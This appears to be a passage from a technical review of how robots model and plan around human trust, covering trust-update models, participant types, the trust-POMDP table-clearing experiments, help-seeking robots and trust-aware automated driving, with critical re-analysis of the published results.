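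A different problem in this experiment is that a message that restored trust made participants' decisions worse, judged by the score they were told to maximise. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, so participants who wanted the highest score should always have steered. Sending the robot would have scored higher on average only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. The score did not account for the effort of steering. Mangalindan and colleagues themselves advise against denials that hide a robot's fault.

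### Differences between people

Guo and Yang's model fitted some people much better than others, and they sorted the 39 participants into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the three regularities. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, and the trust of "oscillators" swung widely. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same types in a task where the rounds formed a sequence.

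In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) repeated the analysis with 130 people and a less reliable threat detector, which was right between 62% and 70% of the time. They classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. The table gives each type's average values in the fitted Beta model and how often its members followed the detector without checking.

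| Type | Initial trust | Gain from a success | Gain from a failure | Followed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 0.64 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 42% |
| Disbeliever | 0.18 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 18% |
| Oscillator | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 40% |

For the Bayesian decision makers, a success added slightly more to the totals than a failure did. At the start, a failure would still have changed their trust about 1.5 times as much as a success, because their initial trust was above one half. Their initial totals were large, at 232 and 128, so a single failure lowered trust by only about 0.003. For disbelievers, a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success. A planner that used the gains of 10 and 20 for everyone would be wrong about both groups.

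The "oscillator" label is less useful to a robot. The sorting used only two measures, a person's average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the Beta model's prediction error, so an oscillator is essentially someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Oscillators' fitted gains were tiny, which shows that the model did not link the swings in their trust to the detector's performance. These people might have been responding to something else, such as their own mistakes, or using the rating scale carelessly.

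Disbelievers were not necessarily wrong. In the 62% condition, only 8 of the detector's 44 alarms were correct, but 54 of its 56 "clear" signals were. It would have been sensible to check every alarm and accept every "clear", but a single trust rating cannot express that attitude. Disbelievers checked 78% of the time and found threats about as well as the others. They scored lower overall because checking took time away from their other task, keeping a moving circle on target.

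Chung and Yang also looked for traits that would predict a person's type. Of 28 characteristics, seven differed significantly between the types, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. A decision tree using the seven traits identified the right type 70% of the time. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everybody would be equally accurate, since 70% of the participants belonged to that type, but the tree also recognised some of the rarer types.

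Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, grouped people by how fast their trust changed. Fifty-one participants supervised a simulated group of robots that searched for survivors, and they reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers fitted a switched linear model, which uses one linear rule when recent performance is above a benchmark and another when it is below:

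new trust = *A* × old trust + *B* × performance + *G*,

with different values of *A*, *B* and *G* in each case. This keeps the simplicity of a linear model but lets good and bad performance have unequal effects.

About 59% of people were "ambivalent", meaning their trust rose and fell at similar speeds. Another 33% were "pessimistic", with trust that fell quickly and rose slowly, and 8%, or about four people, were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. Negativity bias may therefore describe the average person better than it describes most individuals.

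Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first session and predicted trust in the second. They compared the models by their largest error for any one person. A single model for the whole population had the largest error. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups did better than even the models fitted to each individual, probably because the individual models were fitted to patterns in the first session that didn't recur. But the largest error among four people also tends to be smaller than the largest among 51, so group size may explain part of the advantage.

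The fitted values for the pessimistic group are also odd. *B* is negative in both cases, which would mean that better performance lowered these people's trust. The model may have captured a steady drift in their ratings rather than a reaction to the robots. A robot that relied on this model could calculate that it should perform worse to win such a person's trust.

To use a group model, the robot must also identify which group a person belongs to. Williams and colleagues assigned people to groups using each person's trust reports from a full session. A robot meeting a stranger would have to start with the population model and switch to a group model after observing enough of that person's reactions.

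## How can a machine plan around trust that it cannot observe?

A robot has to infer a person's trust from their behavior, but its own actions affect both that trust and the evidence it gets. The trust-POMDP models both effects together. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced it in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) for the table-clearing robot, and extended it in a 2020 journal version.

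### The structure of the trust-POMDP

The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each round has five steps:

1. The robot reaches for one of the remaining objects.
2. The person sees which object it is, and either lets the robot continue or steps in and moves the object themselves.
3. The team receives a reward that depends on the object and the outcome.
4. The person's trust changes.
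5. The robot updates its belief about that trust.

The rewards are as follows:

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the bottle is sealed and the person can pick it up. A success is always worth more than an intervention because it saves the person effort. An object leaves the table whether the robot or the person moves it, so if the person stops the robot from moving the glass, the robot cannot try again for those 3 points.

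The state has a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is which of the five objects are still on the table, so it has 2⁵ = 32 possible values. The hidden part is the person's trust, a whole number from 1 to 7.

Trust summarizes the whole history in this model, so the person's choice depends only on the state of the table, the robot's current move and their trust. Trust changes by the linear Gaussian rule, with separate coefficients for each kind of outcome, such as a success with the can or an intervention at the glass. Chen and colleagues later found that early successes raised trust more than later ones. The linear rule can reproduce this only to the extent that trust was lower early on.

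### When does the person step in?

The trust-behaviour model has two stages. Trust first determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with a particular object:

*b* = *S*(*c* × trust + *d*), where *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function *S* turns any number into a probability. The values of *c* and *d* differ between objects, so a person with a given level of trust can be confident about bottles but doubtful about glasses.

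The person then weighs the possible rewards:

probability of letting the robot continue = *S*(*b* × reward for success + (1 − *b*) × reward for failure).

Stepping in is worth 0, so the person is equally likely to step in or let the robot continue when the expected reward in the brackets is also 0. For the glass, the expected reward is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), or 12*b* − 9, which is 0 when the person thinks the robot has a 75% chance of success. For the can, it is 6*b* − 4, which is 0 at about 67%. For a bottle, it is *b*, which can't be negative, so the person lets the robot continue at least half the time, however little they trust it.

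The rule also never predicts more than a 73% chance that a person will let the robot handle a bottle. Someone who is certain that the robot will succeed has an expected reward of 1, and *S*(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that even this person will step in 27% of the time. The limit comes from the size of the rewards, because the rule has no separate parameter for how consistently people choose the better option. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the points of indifference unchanged but make the predicted choices almost certain on either side of them.

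A more serious problem for a robot in someone's home is that the rule assumes the person shares the designers' rewards. This was reasonable in the experiments, because the researchers told participants what each outcome was worth. But someone whose glass is a family heirloom might put its loss at 27 instead of 9. They would then be indifferent between intervening and letting the robot continue if they thought it had a 90% chance of success. If they thought the chance was 80%, they would let it continue about 5% of the time, whereas a robot that assumed a loss of 9 would expect them to do so 65% of the time. The robot would conclude from the interventions that the owner doubted its skill, when they actually cared more about the glass than it had assumed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are difficult to specify and suggest learning them from people's behaviour.

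### What one choice reveals

Suppose trust has only two levels, and the robot considers them equally likely. A person with low trust thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success with any object, and a person with high trust thinks it has a 90% chance. These numbers are invented, but the choice rule and rewards come from the trust-POMDP.

The robot reaches for the glass. The expected reward is −1.8 for the person with low trust and 1.8 for the person with high trust, so they let the robot continue 14% and 86% of the time. If the person does let it continue, Bayes' rule gives

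probability of high trust = (0.5 × 0.86) / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 0.86.

The table repeats the calculation for the other objects.

| Object | Low trust: lets the robot continue | High trust: lets the robot continue | Belief in high trust after permission | Belief in high trust after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 14% | 86% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Can | 40% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Bottle | 65% | 71% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

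The person's opinion of the robot is the same in every row, so the glass is more informative only because more is at stake. People with low and high trust respond to a bottle in almost the same way because neither group has anything to lose. If trust stayed constant, the robot would need permission for about 19 bottles in a row to learn as much as it does from permission for one glass.

But trust does change, so the update has another step. Suppose a success turns low trust into high trust 30% of the time. After a successful attempt at the glass, the probability of high trust rises from 0.86 to 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14, or 0.90. After a successful attempt at a bottle, it rises from 0.52 to 0.67. The robot learned little from the bottle about the person's earlier trust, but moving it successfully made high trust considerably more likely.

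With seven trust levels, the robot does the same calculation for each one. It multiplies the level's old probability by the probability that a person at that level would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then uses the trust dynamics model to spread each probability over the levels that trust might move to next.

### One action with several effects

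Any attempt can earn a reward, reveal how much the person trusts the robot and change that trust, but the best object for one purpose may not be the best for another. With the same numbers, reaching for the glass first earns 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the can and 0.68 for a bottle. Reaching for the glass also reveals the most about the person's trust, but it is a poor way to build trust because a person with low trust usually stops the attempt and so doesn't see the robot succeed.

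Suppose the table holds only the glass and three bottles, and interventions leave trust unchanged. If the robot moves the glass first, it earns an average of 1.5 points from the glass and 2.06 from the bottles, for a total of 3.56. If it moves the bottles first, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to about 0.74 by the time it reaches for the glass. It earns an average of 2.01 points from the glass and 2.05 from the bottles, for a total of 4.06. The robot loses very little on the bottles by moving them first.

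By the same logic, the policy that Chen and colleagues computed takes the bottles first and the glass last. The policy that ignores trust takes the glass first, then the can and then the bottles. The cautious order follows from the rewards and the two trust models, so nobody has to program it into the trust-POMDP.

Knowing how much the person trusts the robot is of limited use in this version of the task. The robot never fails and will eventually reach for every object, so this information can only change the order. The information is more useful when the robot would probably break the glass and the team does better if the person steps in. In one such variant, the computed policy starts with the can because the person's response shows whether they trust the robot too much.

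### Learning the model from people

For the first version, Chen and colleagues recruited 81 people online and kept the data of 76. Participants watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, watched the result and rated their trust again. Five different objects can be arranged in 120 orders, and the number grows rapidly with more objects, so the researchers did not try to cover every order evenly. The robot followed one of a few chosen orders, such as the glass first or last, in half the trials and a random order in the other half.

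The robot always succeeded in that version. The journal version used data from 222 online participants and included failures. Trust stayed level or fell slightly when the person intervened, and failures lowered trust most when it was high.

The researchers tested whether trust helped to predict interventions by comparing the choice rule with a version that left trust out. In the trust-free version, the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success can differ between objects but never changes. The researchers compared the models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the choices people made, where values closer to zero are better. The trust-based model scored −153.37 and the trust-free model −156.40.

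The difference of 3.03 means that the observed choices are about 21 times as probable under the trust-based model. However, that model also has more freedom to fit the data, which weakens the evidence for it. It has seven parameters, two for each of the three kinds of object and one for the noise in the trust questionnaire. The trust-free model has three, one for each kind of object.

Akaike's criterion, a common rule of thumb, deducts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter. Counting only the three extra parameters in the choice rule shrinks the advantage from 3.03 to 0.03, effectively a tie. Counting the noise parameter as well puts the trust-free model ahead. A conventional significance test with three extra parameters gives a p-value of about 0.11. The gain is clearly not decisive, although these checks are approximate because the researchers used Bayesian estimation instead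 of finding the single best-fitting values.

The two scores probably don't come from all 222 participants. Under either rule, the probability of letting the robot take a bottle is never above 0.73. If 222 people each made three choices about bottles, those choices alone would keep the log-likelihood at or below about −209, which is worse than both published scores. The scores are possible for the 76 people in the first data set, who made 380 choices. If they come from that data set, the trust-based model gave the observed choice a typical probability of 66.8%, and the trust-free model 66.3%.

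Chen and colleagues attribute both models' low scores to large differences between people. The overall scores could also hide a larger benefit from including trust in predictions about the glass. Three of every five choices were about bottles, where trust can have very little influence under the rule, but the planner mostly needs to predict what will happen with the glass. Separate scores for each object would show whether trust improves those predictions.

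Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, fitted the same kind of choice rule to automated driving and found a much larger gain from including trust. They showed 100 people online videos of a car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and asked each person nine times whether they would take over. The log-likelihood was −359.37 for the model with trust and −446.83 for the model without it, a difference far too large for a few extra parameters to explain. Over the 900 choices, the typical probability of the observed choice was 67% with trust and 61% without.

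The cause of the gain is less clear. Some people are consistently cautious about automated cars, report low trust and take over often, while others do the opposite. A model that uses trust scores can distinguish these people, but the trust-free model makes the same prediction for everyone. Trust could therefore improve the fit even if a change in one person's trust had no effect on that person's choices. A planner that tries to build trust depends on such changes affecting choices. A better comparison would give each person a fixed level of caution and then test whether changes in trust still improved the predictions.

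Sheng and colleagues also didn't show participants any crashes or near misses, for ethical reasons, so their data can show how trust responds when the car copes with an incident or a person takes over, but not how it responds to a failure. Participants also only imagined being in the car.

### Computing a policy

A policy for the trust-POMDP must give an action for every combination of objects on the table and every possible belief about trust. Even with two levels of trust, the probability of high trust can be any number from 0 to 1, so the robot can't store a separate action for every belief.

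The robot can instead store a small number of plans, with the value of each plan at every level of trust. Suppose the robot from the two-level example has time for one more attempt and only the glass and the can are left. Reaching for the glass is worth 0.43 points if trust is low and 2.57 if it is high. Reaching for the can is worth 0.80 if trust is low and 1.60 if it is high. When the robot is uncertain about trust, the value of each plan is the average of its two numbers, weighted by the probability of each trust level, so reaching for the glass is better whenever the probability of high trust is above 28%. POMDP researchers call each plan's list of values an alpha vector. In the trust-POMDP, each list has seven numbers, one for each level of trust, and the robot follows the plan with the highest weighted average under its current belief.

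Planning around hidden trust is easier when the robot can see other parts of the state. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues showed how a planner can separate the parts of a state that the robot can see from those it can't. Their example is an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, or 12,500 states in total. If its instruments measure depth and orientation accurately, the planner needs a belief over only the 100 positions.

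The table-clearing robot benefits in the same way. Its task has 224 possible states, because the table can be in 32 arrangements and trust can be at seven levels. A planner that treated everything as hidden would need a probability for each state. The robot can see the table, so it needs only seven probabilities, one for each level of trust, and it looks up the plans for the current arrangement.

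To find the plans, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm that Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008), in *SARSOP*, designed to avoid wasting time on beliefs that a good policy would never produce. It starts from the robot's initial belief and builds a tree of the beliefs that could follow from different actions and responses. For each belief it keeps two estimates of the total reward:

- The lower estimate is a reward that the plans found so far can achieve.
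- The upper estimate is optimistic. It can start, for example, from what the robot could earn if it saw the hidden state.

The algorithm explores the action with the highest upper estimate and the response that adds most to the remaining uncertainty about the total. It passes the results back towards the start of the tree and discards branches that can't be part of a good policy. When the two estimates for the initial belief are close enough, or time runs out, it returns the best policy found so far. The National University of Singapore's *SARSOP* software uses this search and separates visible states from hidden ones.

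The original table-clearing task is small enough to solve without such an algorithm. If the three bottles are interchangeable and the robot never fails, there are 20 possible orders and 32 possible patterns of response, which give 640 complete histories, few enough for a computer to check them all.

Planning quickly becomes difficult as tasks grow or trust is modeled in more detail. With 20 different objects, the table alone has over a million arrangements, and seven levels of trust bring the total to about 7.3 million states. A separate level of trust for each of the five original objects would give 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations of trust levels and more than 500,000 states. Sheng and colleagues put the practical range of SARSOP at about 100,000 states. This is one reason planners keep using a single number for trust, although people clearly judge robots task by task.

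A long horizon adds to the difficulty. Kurniawati and colleagues point out that finding an approximate solution is NP-hard even when the best policy reaches only a small set of beliefs, so an efficient method for every case probably doesn't exist. The problem is much easier if the planner already knows which beliefs matter, and SARSOP tries to discover them as it searches. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) also lists large sets of actions and observations and complicated physical movement as obstacles.

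Alternatively, the robot can plan while it works, starting from its current belief, instead of computing a policy for everything that might happen. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes online planners that sample possible futures as the favoured approach for large or changing environments. These planners still need a model of the person, which may be harder to scale than the planning. A computer can plan for a sixth kind of object in seconds, but finding out how people's trust responds to it takes another study. Sheng and colleagues similarly see the cost of human experiments as the bottleneck for their road map.

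### Making trust part of the goal

In the trust-POMDP, the robot builds trust only if that increases the team's reward. A designer might instead want to require a minimum level of trust, or to choose how much performance to give up for more trust.

Sheng and colleagues let designers make this choice with a planner that can maximise a weighted sum of two objectives, such as a short route and high trust at the destination. On their example map, the planner chose the shortest route when only distance counted, a longer route when only trust counted, and a third route in between when the weights were equal. Varying the weights produces a set of routes for which neither objective can improve without making the other worse, and the driver or the designer can pick from these.

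*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses explicit requirements instead. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". The version used in the paper can also describe the robot's beliefs. In the paper's example, an automated car must visit three intersections in a given order, the driver's trust must never be too low, and at the last intersection the car must assign at least 50% probability to trust being 6 or 7.

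The last requirement depends on the car's belief about trust, so an ordinary reward for reaching a state can't express it. Yu and colleagues therefore translate the whole specification into an automaton, a simple machine that records which parts of the task the car has completed. The planner tracks the car's position, its belief about trust and the state of the automaton together, and searches for the policy most likely to satisfy the specification. The calculated probability of success was about 84% for one specification and 73% for another.

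The published temporal logic formula is precise enough for a computer to plan with, but it does not enforce the intended rule against low trust. It classes trust as too low only when the probability of level 1 is greater than 1, which is impossible. Correcting the threshold would not be enough, because the formula requires acceptable trust only until the statement "the car will eventually complete the route" becomes true. If the car ever completes the route, that statement is true from the start, so the formula never requires acceptable trust during the drive. To enforce the rule, the formula would also have to require acceptable trust until the car arrives.

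In a driving simulator, 18 of 21 people completed the first specification and 17 of 21 the second. Overall, 85% of trips on the trust-aware routes met the requirements, compared with 77.5% on the shortest routes. These percentages would correspond to 34 and 31 trips out of 40, a difference of only about three trips. Average trust was also slightly higher on the trust-aware routes, at 4.60 against 4.39 on the seven-point scale. The drivers said they might have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians, but changing the route would not change how early it brakes.

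### Faster planners and simpler beliefs

Other researchers have used machine learning instead of searching for a policy. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, trained a robot to give advice in a card game by simulating games with a human partner whose trust followed the Beta model. The robot represents its belief about trust as counts of its past successes and failures, and it learns which advice leads to high rewards without building a tree of future beliefs. This avoids much of the calculation, but the robot learns to handle only the kind of partner in the simulation.

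Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, designed a planner fast enough to control a moving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same human driver. The planner's model of the driver has two hidden parts. The slow-changing part is the driver's impression of whether the car tends to give way, which develops over many encounters. The fast-changing part is how much the driver currently cares about getting ahead compared with avoiding a collision.

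The car tracks both parts with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of guesses. It keeps 20 guesses about the driver's impression and, for each of those, 50 about the driver's current priorities. Guesses that would have predicted the driver's recent behaviour gain weight. The planner then compares 100 possible sequences of actions over the next five steps. For each sequence, it follows one average prediction rather than branching into every response the driver might make. A decision takes about 0.11 seconds.

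With this shortcut, the car plans around a single average prediction, so it cannot calculate the benefit of finding something out. That calculation requires separate plans for the person's different possible responses. The trust-POMDP makes these plans, so it can choose an action because the person's response will help it decide what to do next.

This planner also works without estimating trust directly. It assumes that drivers trust a predictable car more, but that they will refuse to let a car merge if it always gives way predictably. A setting controls the balance between being predictable and keeping drivers unsure. In a simulator study with 30 people, median agreement that the car could be trusted to behave safely was 5 out of 7 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one, and 3 for a version that switched between the two. The switching version was about as effective as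 the unpredictable one at getting drivers to yield.

Mun and colleagues report that the filter tracked the drivers' hidden states closely, but they had no independent record of what the drivers thought. They reconstructed the "true" states from the recorded driving, using many of the same assumptions as the filter, including the same formula for how the car's movements affect a driver's impression. Close agreement between the filter's estimates and the reconstructed states is therefore weak evidence that either matches what the drivers believed.

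## Does planning around hidden trust improve teamwork?

Chen and colleagues tested the trust-POMDP by comparing two versions of the table-clearing robot. One followed the trust-POMDP policy, which leaves the glass until last, and the other followed the myopic policy, which starts with the glass. Both robots succeeded at everything they attempted, and neither used the participants' answers to the trust questionnaire.

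### The table-clearing experiments

Online, 201 people watched videos of the robot and chose whether to step in. Another 20 people worked with a real robot in a laboratory. Each person saw only one of the two policies.

| | Online | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People (trust-POMDP, myopic) | 101, 100 | 10, 10 |
| Test of the difference in reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
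| Difference in standard deviations | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Fewer interventions at the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fewer interventions at the glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams earned more with the trust-POMDP robot than with the myopic robot in both experiments. The differences in standard deviations were calculated from the F values and group sizes. The online difference is modest, since a trust-POMDP team would outscore a myopic team about 61% of the time if both were chosen at random. The laboratory difference looks much larger, but with 20 people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

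Each laboratory group had ten people, so a 71% drop in interventions at the glass must mean that seven people stopped the myopic robot and two stopped the trust-POMDP robot. That difference of five people accounts for an average of 1.5 points per team, out of a possible 8.

The robot never failed, so the reward measured only how often people let it act. This makes "team performance" and "fewer interventions" nearly the same result.

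Average trust did not differ significantly between the two policies. People intervened more often with the myopic robot, but Chen and colleagues suggest that larger trust gains among those who let it take the glass first offset this, because early successes raise trust more. If so, the trust-POMDP robot did better because people had already seen it succeed several times before it reached for the glass, not because they trusted it more over the whole task.

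### Planning or just a better order?

The myopic robot had almost no reason to start with the glass. If people's readiness to step in never changes, every order earns the same total before discounting. With the discount factor of 0.99, taking the most valuable object early adds only about a tenth of a point out of 8. A designer who ignored trust could just as well have had the robot clear the table from left to right. The experiments therefore compare a good order with a particularly bad one, and the gap would probably have been smaller with a random order.

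A robot with the fixed rule "easy objects first" would have moved the objects in nearly the same order as the trust-POMDP robot, without estimating trust. Chen and colleagues did not test such a robot, so their results show that the order matters but not that a robot needs to track trust to find a good order. The planner's ability to work out the order itself would be more useful in a task where nobody could guess the right order.

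The experiments also tested only whether the planner could help people who trusted the robot too little. The robot could handle everything, so every intervention was unnecessary and more reliance could only help. The results therefore don't show whether the same planner would keep people alert when they should stop the robot.

### Knowing when to ask for help

A robot can also avoid an unwanted intervention by asking for help first. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied this choice with a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tried alone or asked its supervisor to steer the arm with a joystick. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, earned 1 if it asked for help, and earned nothing if the supervisor interrupted. The robot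 succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had obstacles in the way.

The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust to the behaviour of 33 students. When the robot was handling a hard object, supervisors with high trust let it continue 94% of the time, and those with low trust did so 43% of the time. Under the resulting POMDP policy, the robot never asks for help with an easy object. With a hard one, it asks unless the probability that the supervisor has high trust is above about 0.73.

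That threshold can be checked by hand. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. After allowing for interruptions, an attempt earns an average of about 1.18 points if trust is high and 0.54 if it is low, while asking for help always earns 1. The two options are equally good when the probability of high trust is 0.73, so a robot that considered only the current object would use the same threshold. Any advantage of this policy must come from estimating the supervisor's trust, since planning how to change that trust seems to have made almost no difference to the rule.

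Eighteen other students then worked with both the trust-aware robot and one that never asked for help, collecting 40 objects with each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007), a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The students also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot, averaging 50.7 on a questionnaire after working with it and 44.9 after working with the other (p = 0.034), compared with 44 beforehand.

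The choice of baseline also matters here. Mangalindan and colleagues chose a robot that never asks for help because, averaged over all the students in the first experiment, trying a hard object was worth 1.02 points and asking for help was worth 1, a difference of 0.4 points over 20 hard objects. A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been almost as reasonable a baseline, and supervisors would never have interrupted it at those objects. According to the fitted model, even a robot with perfect knowledge of trust would earn at most 3.5 points more on the 20 hard objects than the robot that always asks for help with them.

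The observed gain is also surprisingly large for this model. Even if trust had stayed low with the robot that never asked and stayed high with the trust-aware one, the model would predict a difference of about 14 points, slightly less than the observed 15-point difference between the medians. The robot failed at random, so luck may have contributed to the gain.

It is uncertain whether asking for help builds trust. In the model, a request for help with a hard object has an estimated 0.13 chance of turning low trust into high trust, but the standard error is 0.17. The questionnaire results are better evidence, though they cannot separate the effect of the requests from the effect of seeing fewer failures.

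Supervisors often have other work to do. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had people follow a moving target while supervising a robot. Their planner used a linear model instead of a POMDP to track engagement as well as trust. It outperformed a baseline policy for most participants.

### Deciding how much evidence to show

An adviser can change how much evidence it shows even when it cannot improve its advice. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, using a simulated search for gunmen. Before entering each of 15 buildings, participants chose light or heavy armour. Searching a building took 7 seconds in heavy armour, or 3 seconds in light armour plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. It gave its recommendation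 alone, with a gauge of the danger, or with both the gauge and seven thermal images from inside the building.

The robot's recommendation alone was not very useful. In buildings where it suggested light armour, someone who followed the suggestion would take 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 in heavy armour, so more trust in the recommendation alone would have slowed people down. The images gave people a chance to spot the robot's mistakes, but also took time to study.

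Akash and colleagues' planner estimated trust from whether people followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to decide, then chose how much evidence to show. They tested three versions, which gave different weights to good decisions and quick ones, in two studies with 100 and 97 people. People made the best decisions when they always saw the images, and decided faster when they always saw less evidence. The three adaptive versions fell between these extremes in both decision quality and speed.

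This gives a designer control over the trade-off, but it does not show that adapting to trust helps. A robot that showed the images in randomly chosen buildings would also fall between the extremes. The adaptive robot would have to produce better decisions than this random one at the same average speed to show that estimating trust helps. Akash and colleagues did not test a random robot.

The hidden state in their model is also easy to infer from behavior. A person with high trust follows the advice 98% of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it more than 99% of the time, so knowing whether someone followed the last recommendation is almost the same as knowing their "trust" at that moment. A planner that used only the person's last response might have done nearly as well.

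### When trust rises but performance doesn't

In the driving-simulator study by Yu and colleagues, the trust-aware routes had slightly higher average trust than the shortest routes and met the requirements slightly more often, but the researchers report no significance test for either difference. The shortest routes took no account of incidents along the way. The requirements included a condition on trust, so the success rate partly measures trust and is not an independent measure of driving.

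They also noticed that watching the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always raise drivers' trust, and that drivers whose trust had been low for a long time struggled to regain it. In the fitted model, the next level of trust depends only on the current level and the latest outcome, so the model cannot represent how long trust has been low.

A robot can also adapt to a person's values. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their choices, to adjust a robot's priorities during a task. In their simulations, sharing the person's values mattered for trust when the overall risk was high. In their study with people, learning those values during the task improved trust and perceived performance when the robot had started with a poor estimate of them.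 However, perceived performance is the participants' opinion and may not reflect what the team achieved.

In a pilot study from March 2026, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a small talking robot. In one puzzle, they looked for a suspect among 24 faces by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when a person seemed stuck or frustrated, while the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the more responsive robot significantly more when spoken communication worked reasonably well, but there was no reliable difference in puzzle accuracy. The sample was small and the assignment to groups was not fully random. The robot also did not plan around a model of trust, so the study shows only that more responsive help can raise trust without improving the result.

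The merging car designed by Mun and colleagues was meant to match the performance of unpredictable rivals while losing less trust. The researchers also tested it on real vehicles, where it merged in ten repeated encounters and the human driver consistently gave way. Higher trust at equal performance is a gain in itself for a car that will meet the same people again, but it differs from the higher scores in the table-clearing task.

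### A planner with no trust variable

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) also treats help-seeking as a POMDP, but does not include trust in the state. The hidden variables include the operator's skill and whether their help would be useful at that moment. A neural network learned when to ask from 134 simulated episodes of exploration. During training, it also learned to predict how far the robot would get alone and how much progress would follow if someone helped.

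Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors, in three ten-minute sessions. They could guide it by marking points on a map, while they also had to check labels on images of objects it had found. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a threshold rule, asking when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, it used the learned policy.

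| | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more area than with the threshold rule and 19% more than with no alerts, and people reported less workload. The effect size for area was 0.47, on a scale from 0 (no consistent order of the three conditions across participants) to 1 (the same order for every participant). Trust did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.331). Teams can therefore do better without trusting the robot more. In Heron and Lau's study, people's trust in the robot increased but their performance did not improve.

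This comparison also had a more useful baseline than the table-clearing experiments, because many working robots already use a threshold rule. But it does not show that trust variables are unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues studied operators who were willing to help but whose main difficulty was divided attention, so they needed to know when to help. In the table-clearing task, people could stop the robot before each attempt, and each success affected whether they would stop the next attempt. A planner for that task needs some way to represent how past outcomes affect the person.

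The robot could also summarise past interaction without a trust variable. It could count its successes and the person's interventions, or learn its own summary of recent events, as Jiang and colleagues' network does from the last 100 time steps. The myopic policy in the table-clearing experiments had no such summary, so its lower score suggests that history matters, but not that trust is the best way to summarise it.

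A trust variable has practical advantages. It can work with little data. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted theirs to data from 33 people, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained their network on more than 99,000 sequences. Researchers can also compare the variable with questionnaire answers, and designers can set a minimum for it, as Yu and colleagues did for their car.

A robot can also benefit from knowing why a person says no. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates only how likely the person is to help. In one session, its estimate fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. This probability may be all a robot needs to divide up the work, but to choose the right response to a refusal, its model must also distinguish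 between the reasons for it. A busy person and one who thinks the robot is shirking may be equally likely to refuse, but an explanation of what the robot can't do is more likely to persuade the second.

A fair test would run the same planning method on the same task twice, once with a trust variable and once with a plain record of recent outcomes and responses. None of these research teams ran that comparison.

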